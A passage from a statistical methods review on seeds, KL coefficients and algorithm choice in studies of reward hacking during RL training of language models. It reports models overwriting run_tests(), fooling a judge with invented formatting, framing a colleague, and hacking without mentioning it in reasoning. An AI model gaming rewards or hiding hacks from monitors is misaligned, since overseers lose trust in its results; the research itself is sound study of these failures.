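The researchers calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per arm for a 90% chance of detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. Both were beyond their budget. These figures are uncertain because three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Across that interval, the number of seeds needed to detect the 6.3-point effect ranges from 3 to about 400 per arm. Researchers can therefore use a three-seed pilot to see that their results are noisy, but not to work out how many seeds they need.

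*Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) found far less variation between seeds. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on competitive programming problems and varied how thoroughly the reward tested each program. A lenient reward ran only tests with small inputs, so a model could earn it with a program too slow for the real task. They repeated three versions of the reward with three seeds each. The standard deviation in the share of problems solved was at most about 0.5 percentage points for the 32-billion-parameter model and about 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter model.

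With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, four seeds per arm would be enough to detect a one-point difference 80% of the time. With Verma's 5 points, it would take almost 400. (The formula treats σ as known, so the true requirement is somewhat higher when there are only a few seeds.)

The share of programs that exceeded the time or memory limit varied more across seeds than the overall score did, but the effect of the reward was much larger than this variation. On hard problems, 17.3% of the 32B model's programs exceeded a limit after training with the most lenient of the three rewards (standard deviation 1.3 points), compared with 8.7% after training with all the tests (0.9 points). Two or three seeds are plenty for a difference this large. More would be expensive, since a full run of this kind took about 11,300 H100 GPU-hours, which would cost about $33,000 at the late-November price.

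One likely reason for the small spread is that these models could already write slow programs and changed their habits gradually. In the run_tests() experiments, the model almost never tried the hack at first, so it had to come across it by chance. The Greek model's failure may also have been closer to sudden, since two runs finished near 76 and the third collapsed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret this more as an occasional breakdown than as even scatter. In such cases a standard deviation describes the results poorly, and researchers learn more by counting how many runs break down.

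The spread also depends on what the researchers measure. In the three Greek runs, the typical length of the model's reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, while the share of answers that ignored the requested format was 10%, 41% and 3%. A study could have enough seeds to support a claim about one outcome but far too few for another.

Researchers can sometimes reduce the standard deviation between seeds (σ) instead of adding seeds. Verma found that compressing a model's weights to four bits cut σ to about a third of its original value, so a comparison that had needed 56 seeds needed only six or seven. But the compressed model may not behave like the original. Verma had earlier claimed, from one seed, that the compression did not reduce quality, and later had to retract this.

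### Why more evaluation answers are not enough

Sampling another thousand answers from a trained model takes far less compute than training another model. The extra answers give a more precise measurement of that model but provide no evidence about what would have happened with a different seed.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, separately measured how much safety scores vary between repeats of the same test and between training seeds. They fine-tuned small models on harmless instructions and checked how often the models then complied with 440 unsafe requests. They ran this test five times on the same model, and also trained five models with different seeds. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter model's harmful compliance score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

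Fine-tuning made the models more harmful than the originals in every setting, so a single seed would probably have been enough to show this. The one-billion-parameter models also behaved worse on average when their outputs were sampled more randomly, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a team with one seed could have concluded the opposite.

The arithmetic is similar for any average over several runs. Its standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is

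√((σ² + e²) / n)

where n is the number of runs, σ is again the standard deviation between seeds, and e is the error from testing each model on a limited number of answers. Take three runs with σ = 5 points and e = 2 points. The standard error is 3.1 points. Ten times as many evaluation answers would cut it only to 2.9, and an unlimited number would leave it at about the same level. Ten runs with the original evaluation would bring it down to 1.7.

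This affects how to read the significance tests in the run_tests() benchmark. For each problem, Wong and colleagues averaged 30 scores, ten from each of an arm's three models, and then compared arms with a paired t-test across problems. This test can show that these three models hack more than the three trained without the loophole, but it doesn't estimate what a fourth seed would do. In the arm where one run of three hacked, adding problems could make the p-value arbitrarily small, but the evidence about new seeds would still be one hacking run in three.

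Sometimes the evaluation is too small to give a reliable score. For a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 points either way with 36 questions and 4.4 with 500. One of Verma's models scored 66.7% on a trivia test with about 36 questions and 55.6% with 500. A team with such a small test should enlarge it before paying for more training. Verma also warns against treating checkpoints from one run as separate runs. Checkpoints show how much a score varies during training, but they all share one seed.

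### When one run is enough

One seed is defensible when the variation within a single run limits how far off the answer could be. In Verma's example, a method for speeding up text generation, the result barely varied from prompt to prompt and changed by only 1.6 percentage points across different levels of randomness in the output, so he put the uncertainty at about 2 points without running a second seed. One seed can also be enough for measurements of processing speed if they cover repeated batches. Claims of a small gain in accuracy or of stability across runs need more than one.

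A single run can show that a model is able to find a loophole, and a single failure can disprove the claim that a countermeasure always works. But one run in which the countermeasure succeeds proves very little, since its failure rate could still be as high as 95%.

Wong and colleagues tested whether the hacking depended on one exact setup by trying two other wordings of the prompt and two other loopholes, with one run each. The model learned to hack within 200 steps every time, which supports the claim that the behaviour is not a quirk of the original prompt. However, with a wording that explained how the tests report errors, the trained model hacked in only about 21% of its answers, compared with 79% for the original wording. A single run with the new wording is not enough to tell whether the wording or the seed caused the difference.

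## When a different algorithm or KL coefficient changes the conclusion

A few studies have varied more than the seed, changing the algorithm, the KL coefficient or both. Some of the effects they reported held in every configuration, others kept their direction but changed greatly in size, and a few reversed.

### Hacking at several KL coefficients

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce an Anthropic experiment in which models that had learned to reward hack also misbehaved in unrelated situations. They had no access to Anthropic's models or training setup, so they used four open-weight models: Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. They trained all four with DAPO on programming problems with three loopholes. One loophole let a program pass by quitting with a success signal before the tests had finished.

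In one set of runs, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. The team trained four models with β at 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and each learned to hack for most of these values. In another set, the prompt did not mention the loopholes, and the models learned about them beforehand from about 70,000 synthetic documents. The team kept β at 0 and ran two seeds per model. With both seeds, the two Olmo models learned to hack and the two GPT-OSS models did not.

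The agreement across β is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three values are small. In a group where every answer either passes or fails, DAPO's division by the standard deviation puts passing answers at least 2 points above failing ones. With a gap of 2 and β = 0.02, the formula for the optimal model multiplies the odds of a successful hack over a failed attempt by roughly e¹⁰⁰. Even β = 0.1, which the team also tried on the larger Olmo model, gives a factor of almost 500 million. Penalties this weak can only delay hacking, which is consistent with the team's finding that models learned to hack faster at lower β. The runs provide little evidence about what a strong penalty would do.

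The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. The team averaged the rate of misaligned answers over several tests, including one that lets the model frame a colleague. When the prompt described the loopholes, the smaller Olmo model scored 4.0% with β at 0 and 4.3% with β at 0.02. When the model had learned about them from documents, two runs with different seeds scored 12.8% and 10.0%, and the model framed the colleague in 65% and 39% of cases. In these runs, how the model learned about the loopholes mattered far more than β.

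The KL coefficient may have had a subtler effect. In both Olmo models, the run with β = 0.02 hacked without mentioning the hack in its written reasoning more often than the run with β = 0. If this held generally, raising β could make hacking harder for developers to detect by reading a model's reasoning. The team sensibly declined to claim this effect, because it had only these two comparisons and no further seeds. Two comparisons would point the same way half the time even if β made no difference.

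The team also tested a countermeasure, inoculation prompting, on the smaller Olmo model with β at 0.02. Anthropic had found that presenting hacking as acceptable reduced the wider misbehaviour. In the institute's runs, models trained with such prompts had the highest misbehaviour rates on two of the tests, though the rates were low and the error bars wide. Nobody can say which difference caused this apparent reversal, because the model, the algorithm, the training problems and β may all have differed from Anthropic's. Later sweeps suggested that removing the KL penalty produces more misbehaviour, so β = 0.02 may have left little misbehaviour for the countermeasure to reduce.

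### A trend that holds while the direction changes

Researchers can vary the settings much more thoroughly with a very small model. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a model with 101,706 parameters to multiply single digits. There were 64 problems, and the model could answer each with any two-digit string, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of every answer. They deliberately built the checker to accept one wrong answer to each problem as well as the correct one. In some runs each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and in others many or all of the problems shared one.

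Sharing matters because all the problems train the same weights. If the checker accepts a wrong answer on one problem, training makes the model more likely to give that answer there and, to some extent, on every other problem. Training on problems where the checker rejects the answer makes the model less likely to give it. A wrong answer that works on only one problem is therefore discouraged by training on the other 63, unlike one that works on all of them. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model, the effect of sharing disappeared.

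They ran ten seeds in each of three training setups. Two calculated the average update exactly, one with Adam and the other with plain SGD. RLOO and Dr. GRPO would approach this exact update with unlimited samples. The third setup sampled groups of eight answers and normalized the rewards as GRPO does, but without clipping or a KL penalty. The table shows how much the hack fraction, the share of rewarded answers that are wrong, changed from its starting value of about 0.13. It omits two settings where training broke down.

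| Setup | Learning rate | Wrong answer works on one problem | Wrong answer works on all 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact update, Adam | 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| Exact update, Adam | 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| Exact update, Adam | 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| Exact update, Adam | 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| Sampled GRPO | 0.0003 | −0.102 | −0.032 |
| Sampled GRPO | 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 |
| Sampled GRPO | 0.003 | −0.077 | +0.869 |
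| Exact update, SGD | 0.3 | −0.077 | +0.867 |
| Exact update, SGD | 1 | +0.153 | +0.771 |

In every row, hacking ends higher when the wrong answer works everywhere (the universal flaw), so this conclusion holds across the algorithms, numerical optimizers and learning rates. But whether training increases or reduces hacking depends on the learning rate. With exact updates and Adam, training reduced hacking of the universal flaw at the lowest learning rate and greatly increased it at 0.003.

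With exact updates and Adam, the model earned nearly the maximum reward on the universal flaw at learning rates of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01, but the change in the hack fraction ranged from almost nothing to +0.87. A team that tuned its learning rate by reward alone could have chosen any of the three without noticing the difference in hacking.

The table also shows that a modest change in learning rate can have almost the same effect as a change of algorithm. At a learning rate of 0.001, switching from exact updates to sampled GRPO raises the change for the universal flaw from +0.028 to +0.623. Keeping exact updates and tripling the learning rate raises it to +0.600. Anyone who compared the two algorithms only at 0.001 would have concluded that GRPO causes hacking and missed the effect of the learning rate.

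Li and colleagues also compared two repairs to a checker that accepted both a universal wrong answer and a separate wrong answer for each problem. One repair removed the universal answer and the other removed all the separate ones, so each closed 64 loopholes. Removing the universal answer led to higher accuracy at both learning rates they tried, by 8 percentage points at 0.001 and 38 at 0.003.

Raising the KL coefficient, β, preserved hacking that training without a KL penalty reduced. When the wrong answer worked on only one problem, training without the penalty lowered the hack fraction by 0.104 and reached 97.8% accuracy. With β at 0.3, the hack fraction stayed at its starting value and accuracy was only 82.1%.

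The formula for the optimal model explains why. The correct answer g and the accepted wrong answer h both earn a reward of 1, so training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, and their ratio does not change:

π(h | x) / π(g | x) = π_ref(h | x) / π_ref(g | x)

At the optimum, a KL penalty with any β above zero keeps whatever mix of honest and dishonest successes the reference model had. The penalty therefore helps or hurts depending on whether training without it would make that mix worse or better.

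We should not expect any of these magnitudes in a language model. Qwen3-4B has about 40,000 times as many parameters, its answers run to hundreds of words instead of two digits, and it found the run_tests() loophole unaided, whereas Li and colleagues planted their wrong answers in the model's initial training. The small size did make the experiment affordable, because every run fitted on ordinary CPUs.

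The mechanism may still carry over. Li and colleagues suggest that it could explain why earlier studies disagree about whether training amplifies hacking. In one study that found no amplification, each flaw was specific to a single task, while in another that found amplification, the model could edit the test file, a hack that works on every task. Overwriting run_tests() also works on every problem, so by this reasoning it is the kind of hack for which the learning rate mattered most. Li and colleagues have not yet tested the idea on a language model.

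### KL penalties in larger models

In language models, too, a KL penalty can help or hurt depending on the rest of the experiment. Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems with Dr. GRPO. Depending on the run, either a fixed rule compared the final answer with the correct one or a small language model judged the answer. They compared no penalty, a KL penalty (β = 0.05), and their own countermeasure, gradient regularization, which steers training away from solutions where a small change in the model would sharply change the reward. The table gives accuracy on the test problems.

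| Reward | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about 8 points. With the judge, it kept the larger model's score from collapsing to 1.9%, far below the 37.5% it had scored before training. The models had learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The smaller model's 3.5-point gain with the judge is too small to be convincing with three seeds. Advice to use or drop the KL penalty therefore depends on the kind of reward.

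Gradient regularization came first in all four rows. However, the researchers did not tune β for these experiments, so a better value might narrow its lead over the KL penalty. They did tune β when training on preferences about general instructions, and gradient regularization again came first at all three model sizes. They then repeated the whole process twice at the middle size, with a new starting model and a new reward model each time. In one of the three runs at that size, gradient regularization lost by 42.4% to 40.2% to reference resets, a method that periodically replaces the reference model with the current one.

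The effect of a KL penalty also depends on how often the reference model is reset, not just on β. Each round of training with a new reference multiplies an answer's probability by another factor of exp(r/β), so five rounds at β = 0.3 have the same theoretical optimum as one round at β = 0.06. When Ackermann and colleagues compared the two on a summarization task, both runs scored similarly on the reward model used for training. But a larger "gold" model, which stood in for true quality, rated the summaries from the run with resets much higher, which means the run without resets had exploited the training reward more.

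Ono and colleagues varied the KL coefficient β while testing a countermeasure called SignCert-PO. It reduces, or even reverses, an answer's effect on training if a slight change in the reward model would move that answer across the group's average. They trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts and measured how often a gold model preferred its summaries to human ones. With β at 0.01, SignCert-PO won 60.0% of these comparisons and plain Dr. GRPO won 21.0%. SignCert-PO was also ahead at 0.005. At 0.001 quality collapsed under both, so the countermeasure adds to a KL penalty but does not replace it.

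The 39-point lead also depends on when in training the models are compared. The lead was measured at the end of training, when Dr. GRPO had already declined. At their best points, SignCert-PO reached 62.1% and Dr. GRPO 55.8%, a gap of only 6 points. The choice also reverses one ranking. DPO, an algorithm that learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, beat Dr. GRPO by 49.2% to 21.0% at the end of training but lost to it by 52.3% to 55.8% when each was at its best.

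The amount of data used to train the reward model mattered too. Ono and colleagues had used 116,000 pairs of summaries. With ten times as many, SignCert-PO at its best setting beat plain Dr. GRPO by 77.9% to 55.3%. With 2.3 million, plain Dr. GRPO scored 64.1%, and SignCert-PO scored between 43.0% and 56.1% at the six settings they tried. These were single runs, and the researchers noticed signs that the reward model had overfitted its data. The ranking also changed with the model being trained. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, a rival countermeasure called BSPO scored 78.3%, ahead of SignCert-PO's 66.0%.

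The tuning of β may also have affected the size of the lead. Ackermann and colleagues used the same size of Pythia model, the same summarization task and the same gold model as Ono and colleagues, and their tuned version of plain Dr. GRPO won 62.2% of comparisons. That is about three times the 21.0% that Ono and colleagues report for plain Dr. GRPO, and slightly more than SignCert-PO's score. Ackermann and colleagues searched values of β between 0.03 and 0.08, while Ono and colleagues tried 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, none of which is in that range.

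The KL coefficient may not be the main reason for the difference, because the first team also trained its reward model on more than twice as many pairs. But a wide gap between tested values can make an untreated arm look worse than it would at its best coefficient, which makes a countermeasure look better. A sweep prevents this only if it tests closely enough spaced values around the best one for every arm.

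### Comparing algorithms at the same distance

The same KL coefficient, such as 0.05, doesn't hold every algorithm equally close to the reference model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by plotting reward against the KL divergence that each model actually reached. The paper compares PPO, GRPO, DPO and best-of-N. Best-of-N involves no training; the model writes N answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one.

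They also worked out the best result that any method could achieve. For the optimal model π, the gain in average reward over the starting model is

β · [KL(π ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π)]

and they show how to estimate it from the starting model's answers alone, before any training. On a safety task and a summarization task, best-of-N came close to this limit. PPO, GRPO and DPO all fell well short. The conclusion that training wastes some of the available reward therefore survives a change of algorithm and of task. It also means that formulas for the optimal model, including the ones used above, are a poor guide to how far a particular run will get.

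The same paper proves that errors in the reward become exponentially more harmful as β falls. Suppose a judge overrates a certain kind of answer by 0.5. At β = 0.1, the optimal model favours that kind by an extra factor of e⁵, or about 150. At β = 0.05, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A rare hack could therefore be negligible at one value of β and dominant at half that value. Halving β again would change little, because the model would already hack almost every time. Experiments at two values of β on the same side of this transition will give similar results, which may wrongly suggest that the conclusion doesn't depend on β.

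### Effects of a single component

The clearest evidence that the algorithm can change a conclusion comes from a task without reward hacking. Bereket and Leskovec trained models to forecast events that are partly random. In their main experiment, Qwen3-4B estimated the probability that disrupting one gene would strongly affect a particular feature of a cell. The average gap between the forecast probabilities and the actual frequencies was 0.29 under GRPO, but about 0.04 under PPO, RLOO and a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. Models trained with each of the four algorithms were right 67% or 68% of the time, so a study that measured only accuracy would have found no difference between them.

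A small example shows how GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model's group contains two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The 0.9 forecast scores 0.25 higher than the other if the event happens and 1.10 lower if it doesn't, so on average it scores 0.15 lower, as it should. But dividing by the standard deviation turns both gaps into 2. The 0.9 forecast is then ahead by 2 in seven cases out of ten and behind by 2 in the other three, for an average lead of 0.8. GRPO therefore rewards the forecast that scores higher more often, even if it scores much lower the rest of the time.

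By the same arithmetic, the choice of algorithm could reverse the effect of a countermeasure, because an unreliable monitor also makes the reward random. In the same group of one hack and three honest failures, the hack earns 1 if the monitor misses it and −5 if the monitor catches it, which happens 40% of the time. Under Dr. GRPO, the hack's average advantage is 0.4 × (−3.75) + 0.6 × 0.75 = −1.05, so training discourages it. Under GRPO, it is 0.4 × (−1.73) + 0.6 × 1.73 = +0.35, so training encourages it, and a harsher penalty would not help. This calculation covers only one kind of group, and nobody seems to have tested it in a full training run. But it is a reason to repeat an experiment on penalties with Dr. GRPO if the monitor misses many hacks.

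Clipping can matter as much as normalization. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with random rewards. Its score on a standard set of problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when rewards depended on the correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from something else.

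The researchers traced the gain from random rewards to GRPO's clipping, which leaves unlikely tokens little room to grow. A token with a probability of 0.9, by contrast, has a lower limit of 0.72 and an upper limit of 1.08, which it can never reach. Over many random updates, this favours whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which correlated with correct answers, and random rewards made it do so more often. Without clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain. Random rewards also often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama and Olmo.

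Clipping has no effect with a single update per batch, so two teams could both report using GRPO and get opposite results with random rewards. In the forecasting experiments, however, Bereket and Leskovec found that neither the clipping limit nor the number of updates per batch made a noticeable difference. Because a setting can determine the result of one experiment without affecting another, researchers cannot draw up a single list of settings that every study has to vary.

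### Which claims depend most on the settings

Claims about why a result occurs most need testing in other configurations. Researchers who had seen only the GRPO runs might have concluded that reinforcement learning makes forecasts overconfident, or that random rewards can teach mathematics. In both cases, a run that removed one component and left the rest unchanged corrected the explanation. Switching from GRPO to PPO would have been less informative, because it changes the baseline, the normalization and often the tuning at once.

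Effect sizes are nearly as fragile. If a countermeasure improves accuracy by 38 points, that figure depends as much on the learning rate and stopping point as on the countermeasure. Rankings are more reliable when the gap is wide and every arm has been tuned equally, but a different reward model or a longer run can still reverse them.

The claim that a model can learn a particular hack depends least on these settings, since one successful run is enough to establish it. A claim that the model does not learn the hack is much weaker, because a slightly lower KL coefficient or another hundred steps might have been enough for the model to learn it.

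These cases cannot show how often a change of algorithm or β overturns a published result. Researchers have more reason to write a paper when GRPO and PPO produce different results than when they produce the same results, which makes reversals look more common than they are. But the inventors of a countermeasure choose the settings and usually report the ones in which it works, which makes reversals look rarer. Ono and colleagues, for instance, chose the settings for every method, including their own, by its win rate on the evaluation prompts.

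None of the studies cited here tests whether a countermeasure that stops a language model from hacking under GRPO also does so under PPO. The experiments that compare algorithms directly used a tiny model, a forecasting task or general measures of reward, while the studies of countermeasures in language models mostly varied β under one algorithm. Ono and colleagues derived versions of SignCert-PO for REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO but tested it only with Dr. GRPO. To estimate how often a different algorithm would change the conclusion, researchers would have to select published countermeasures without regard to how robust they seem, rerun each with a second, properly tuned algorithm, and report every outcome.

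## How to compare the value of another seed with another configuration

A team that has the compute for nine more comparisons could run nine seeds in one configuration, one seed in each of nine configurations, or something in between. The better choice depends on whether the countermeasure's effect varies more between seeds or between configurations, and on how much effort it takes to get a new configuration working.

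### Two sources of variation

Take a pair of runs with the same configuration and the same seed, one with the countermeasure and one without. The effect is the treated run's result minus the untreated run's, for example in the percentage of problems solved honestly. Suppose this effect varies across configurations with a standard deviation of σ_c, and across seeds within a configuration with a standard deviation of σ_s. If a team runs n pairs in each of m configurations, the variance of the average effect is

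σ_c²/m + σ_s²/(mn)

More seeds per configuration shrink only the second term. More configurations shrink both, because each new configuration also brings new seeds. With nine pairs and both spreads at 10 points, the standard errors are:

| Configurations | Seeds in each | Standard error of the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10.5 points |
| 3 | 3 | 6.7 points |
| 9 | 1 | 4.7 points |

Even an unlimited number of seeds in one configuration would leave an error of 10 points, the same as one pair in each of two configurations. In general, one configuration is never worth more than 1 + σ_s²/σ_c² pairs from separate configurations, however many seeds it has.

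All this assumes that researchers are making a claim about configurations in general. If they claim only that a penalty works under GRPO at one value of β, the first term disappears and nine seeds give an error of 3.3 points. σ_c is the spread of the effect, not of the raw scores. If a lower KL coefficient raises hacking by 20 points in both arms, the difference between them doesn't change.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured the same limit on five ordinary machine-learning tasks. Their ideal procedure retunes the model's settings before every repeat. The usual shortcut tunes once and then changes only the random starting weights. On the task where this shortcut worked best, a large number of repeats was equivalent to about two ideal ones. When they also varied the data split, the data order and every other random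 choice except the tuning, the repeats were equivalent to between 2 and 100 ideal ones, depending on the task. A hundred of these repeats took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for the ideal procedure.

### The best number of seeds per configuration

The nine-configuration design looks unbeatable only because the table ignores the cost of setting up a configuration. Let S be that cost and P the cost of one pair, so that the whole experiment costs m(S + nP). Multiplying this by the variance gives

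(σ_c² + σ_s²/n)(S + nP)

The number of configurations has dropped out, so the best n is the same for any budget. Two parts of the product depend on n: σ_c²Pn, which grows with it, and σ_s²S/n, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

n = √[(S/P) × (σ_s²/σ_c²)]

If setting up a configuration costs as much as running nine pairs and the two spreads are equal, the best n is 3. The next table compares designs a team could run for the cost of 36 pairs, again with both spreads at 10 points.

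| Configurations | Seeds in each | Cost, in pairs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 30 | 8.2 points |
| 3 | 3 | 36 | 6.7 points |
| 2 | 9 | 36 | 7.5 points |
| 1 | 27 | 36 | 10.2 points |

*The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula, which it credits to Cochran's work on sampling, to research by AI agents. The agents wrote several programs for each machine-learning idea, and the researchers ran each program with three seeds. At least 69% of the programs that finished had identical scores across all three, so one seed per program was the best use of the budget. A second seed would have been worthwhile only if writing a program had cost about 10 to 13 times as much as running a seed. When the two spreads are equal, the threshold is much lower, and a second seed is worthwhile once set-up costs more than two pairs.

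The cost of setting up a new configuration depends on what changes. In the run_tests() experiment, a pair without a monitor costs about $82 at the original prices. For a new algorithm, five trial learning rates and three failed runs cost as much as four pairs, so two seeds per configuration is best if results vary as much between seeds as between configurations. If an engineer also spends a week on the code, at $3,000, the set-up cost rises to about 41 pairs and the best number of seeds to six. A new value of β needs no new code, so one or two seeds are enough. If coding agents reduce the engineering cost, it is therefore better to run more configurations with fewer seeds in each.

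### Estimating the two spreads

The ratio of the spread between seeds to the spread between configurations is harder to find than the costs. In *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025), which measured how well fine-tuned GPT-2 models protected their training data, the standard deviation between seeds was usually about half of that between configurations. In the strictest privacy setting, the two standard deviations were equal for the smaller model. A ratio of one half would halve the best number of seeds compared with a ratio of one.

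*Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026) reports that seeds mattered even less in 90 short training runs, where run length and the model's settings explained most of the variation. But its six settings included two of the best and two of the worst from earlier runs, which exaggerates the difference between settings.

Some of the apparent spread between algorithms may also come from poor tuning. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, used nearly a million GPU-hours to train small models for robotics, navigation and games from recorded data. With settings based on the original papers, the algorithm BCQ beat IQL across 49 datasets, but after thorough tuning IQL performed better.

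These studies compare scores, but none measures how much the effect of a reward-hacking countermeasure varies. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) shows how to measure this. It compares two agent designs in a small simulated world, using three pilot seeds and then 27 more fixed in advance. It splits the variation into differences between seeds, differences between maps, interactions between seeds and maps, and evaluation noise. It then uses these to calculate the error of an experiment with any given number of seeds, maps and evaluations. Configurations could replace maps in this method, but few teams would have the budget to run 30 seeds of each.

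Medical researchers face a similar problem when several patients share a therapist, who affects all of them much as a configuration affects all its seeds. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* recommends planning for the largest plausible spreads when the true ones are unknown.

A wrong guess costs little. Suppose set-up costs as much as nine pairs and σ_s could be anywhere from half to twice σ_c. The best number of seeds then ranges from two to six. A team that always used three would need to spend at most 12% more than one that knew the best number.

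### Configurations are a chosen list

The variance formula treats configurations as random draws from a large population, but researchers choose from a short list of algorithms, some of which are closely related. RLOO, for example, is nearly identical to Dr. GRPO, so a team that averages results from GRPO, Dr. GRPO and RLOO counts almost the same effect twice. The average is only as precise as one from 1.8 independent configurations.

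People who invent a countermeasure also favour configurations in which it works, and Ning and colleagues measured this kind of bias. The best-scoring program they picked for the winning idea beat the baseline by 0.48 percentage points on new data, but fresh programs written for the same idea beat the baseline by only 0.10. With agents that had more freedom, the figures were 0.80 and 0.35. Running more seeds of the chosen program would have measured its 0.48-point gain more precisely, but would not have shown that the gain was smaller for fresh programs.

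Researchers also disagree about which configurations belong on the list. In a similar dispute about statistical models in social science, *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (Quantitative Social Research, 2025) reports her argument that a few well-justified models test a result better than billions of mechanically generated ones, and that including unjustified models makes solid findings look uncertain. *Reply to Auspurg* (Ganslmeier and Vlandas, 2025) answers that experts often disagree about what is justified, and that a popular choice can itself add bias. Both points apply to training runs. A grid that includes PPO with an unsuitable learning rate will make a sound countermeasure look fragile. But researchers who may drop any configuration they consider unreasonable can drop the ones in which their method fails.

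An average can also hide a reversal. A countermeasure that helps by 40 points under GRPO and hurts by 10 under PPO has the same average effect as one that helps by 15 under both, but only the second helps someone who trains with PPO. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) points out that the same thing can happen among seeds. If four seeds improve by 2 points and a fifth falls by 13, the average change is −1 point, although most runs improved.

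Bouthillier and colleagues recommend measuring how often one method beats another, and suggest 75% of the time as a standard for a meaningful improvement. In simulations with 50 repeats of each method, this test missed about 30% of the meaningful improvements, while the common practice of requiring a large enough difference in averages missed about 90%. A study with three configurations has far too few results for this test, but it can report the effect in each one.

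Finding a reversal takes more seeds per configuration than estimating an average. Nine configurations with one seed each give the smallest error in the first table, but if σ_s is 10 points, a single result of −10 could easily be chance. Three seeds reduce the error for that configuration to 5.8 points, and nine reduce it to 3.3. A team that wants to know where a countermeasure fails should therefore run more seeds per configuration than the formula gives.

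### How far one result should change a belief

A Bayesian calculation avoids treating algorithms as random draws. It multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a countermeasure has worked under GRPO, and we want to know whether its effect is general or specific to GRPO. A general effect might pass a test under a new algorithm with probability 0.9, and a GRPO-specific effect with probability 0.4, so a pass would multiply the odds that the effect is general by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. Both kinds of effect should usually pass under a new GRPO seed, say with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.85, so a pass there would multiply the odds by only about 1.06.

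| Test | Belief beforehand | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New algorithm | 50% | 69% | 14% |
| New seed, same algorithm | 50% | 51% | 40% |

With these illustrative numbers, researchers would need about 14 successful seeds to match one success under a new algorithm. A failure under the new algorithm changes the belief even more than a success does, provided the researchers tuned the algorithm properly.

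The likelihood ratio depends on the question. If a countermeasure has worked only once, the more pressing doubt may be whether that run was lucky. A new seed might then pass with probability 0.9 if the countermeasure works and 0.3 if it doesn't, so a pass would triple the odds that it works. After five or six successful seeds, luck is no longer a plausible explanation, and another seed adds little.

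### When varied evidence helps

Philosophers call a result robust if different methods of detecting it agree. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that methods differ in the relevant sense when a new one can rule out an explanation that the earlier ones left open. His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He found the same motion in other kinds of pollen, which ruled out something peculiar to the first plant. He then found it in powdered minerals, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. Most of these experiments were very similar, but each ruled out a rival to the explanation physicists eventually accepted, the motion of molecules in the liquid.

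The gain from ruling out a rival explanation depends on how plausible the rival was. Suppose the favoured explanation has a probability of 50%, a rival has 30%, and everything else has 20%. A test that eliminates only the rival raises the favoured explanation to 71%. If the rival had only 2% and the favoured explanation still had 50%, the same test would raise the favoured explanation to 51%.

For a countermeasure tested under GRPO, one serious alternative explanation is that the result depends on GRPO's division by the standard deviation. A run with Dr. GRPO can rule this out. After that, a run with RLOO adds almost nothing, although it would count as another algorithm on a checklist. A success under PPO would rule out more alternative explanations at once, because PPO differs from GRPO in several components.

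Varied evidence can even be weaker than repeated evidence. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) considers an instrument that either works perfectly or gives random readings. In one example, the instrument has a 20% chance of working, and a broken one gives a positive reading 20% of the time. Two positive readings from the same instrument raise the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 80%, while one from each of two instruments raises it to only 77%. A broken instrument would seldom give two positives in a row, so the repeated reading is evidence that the instrument works.

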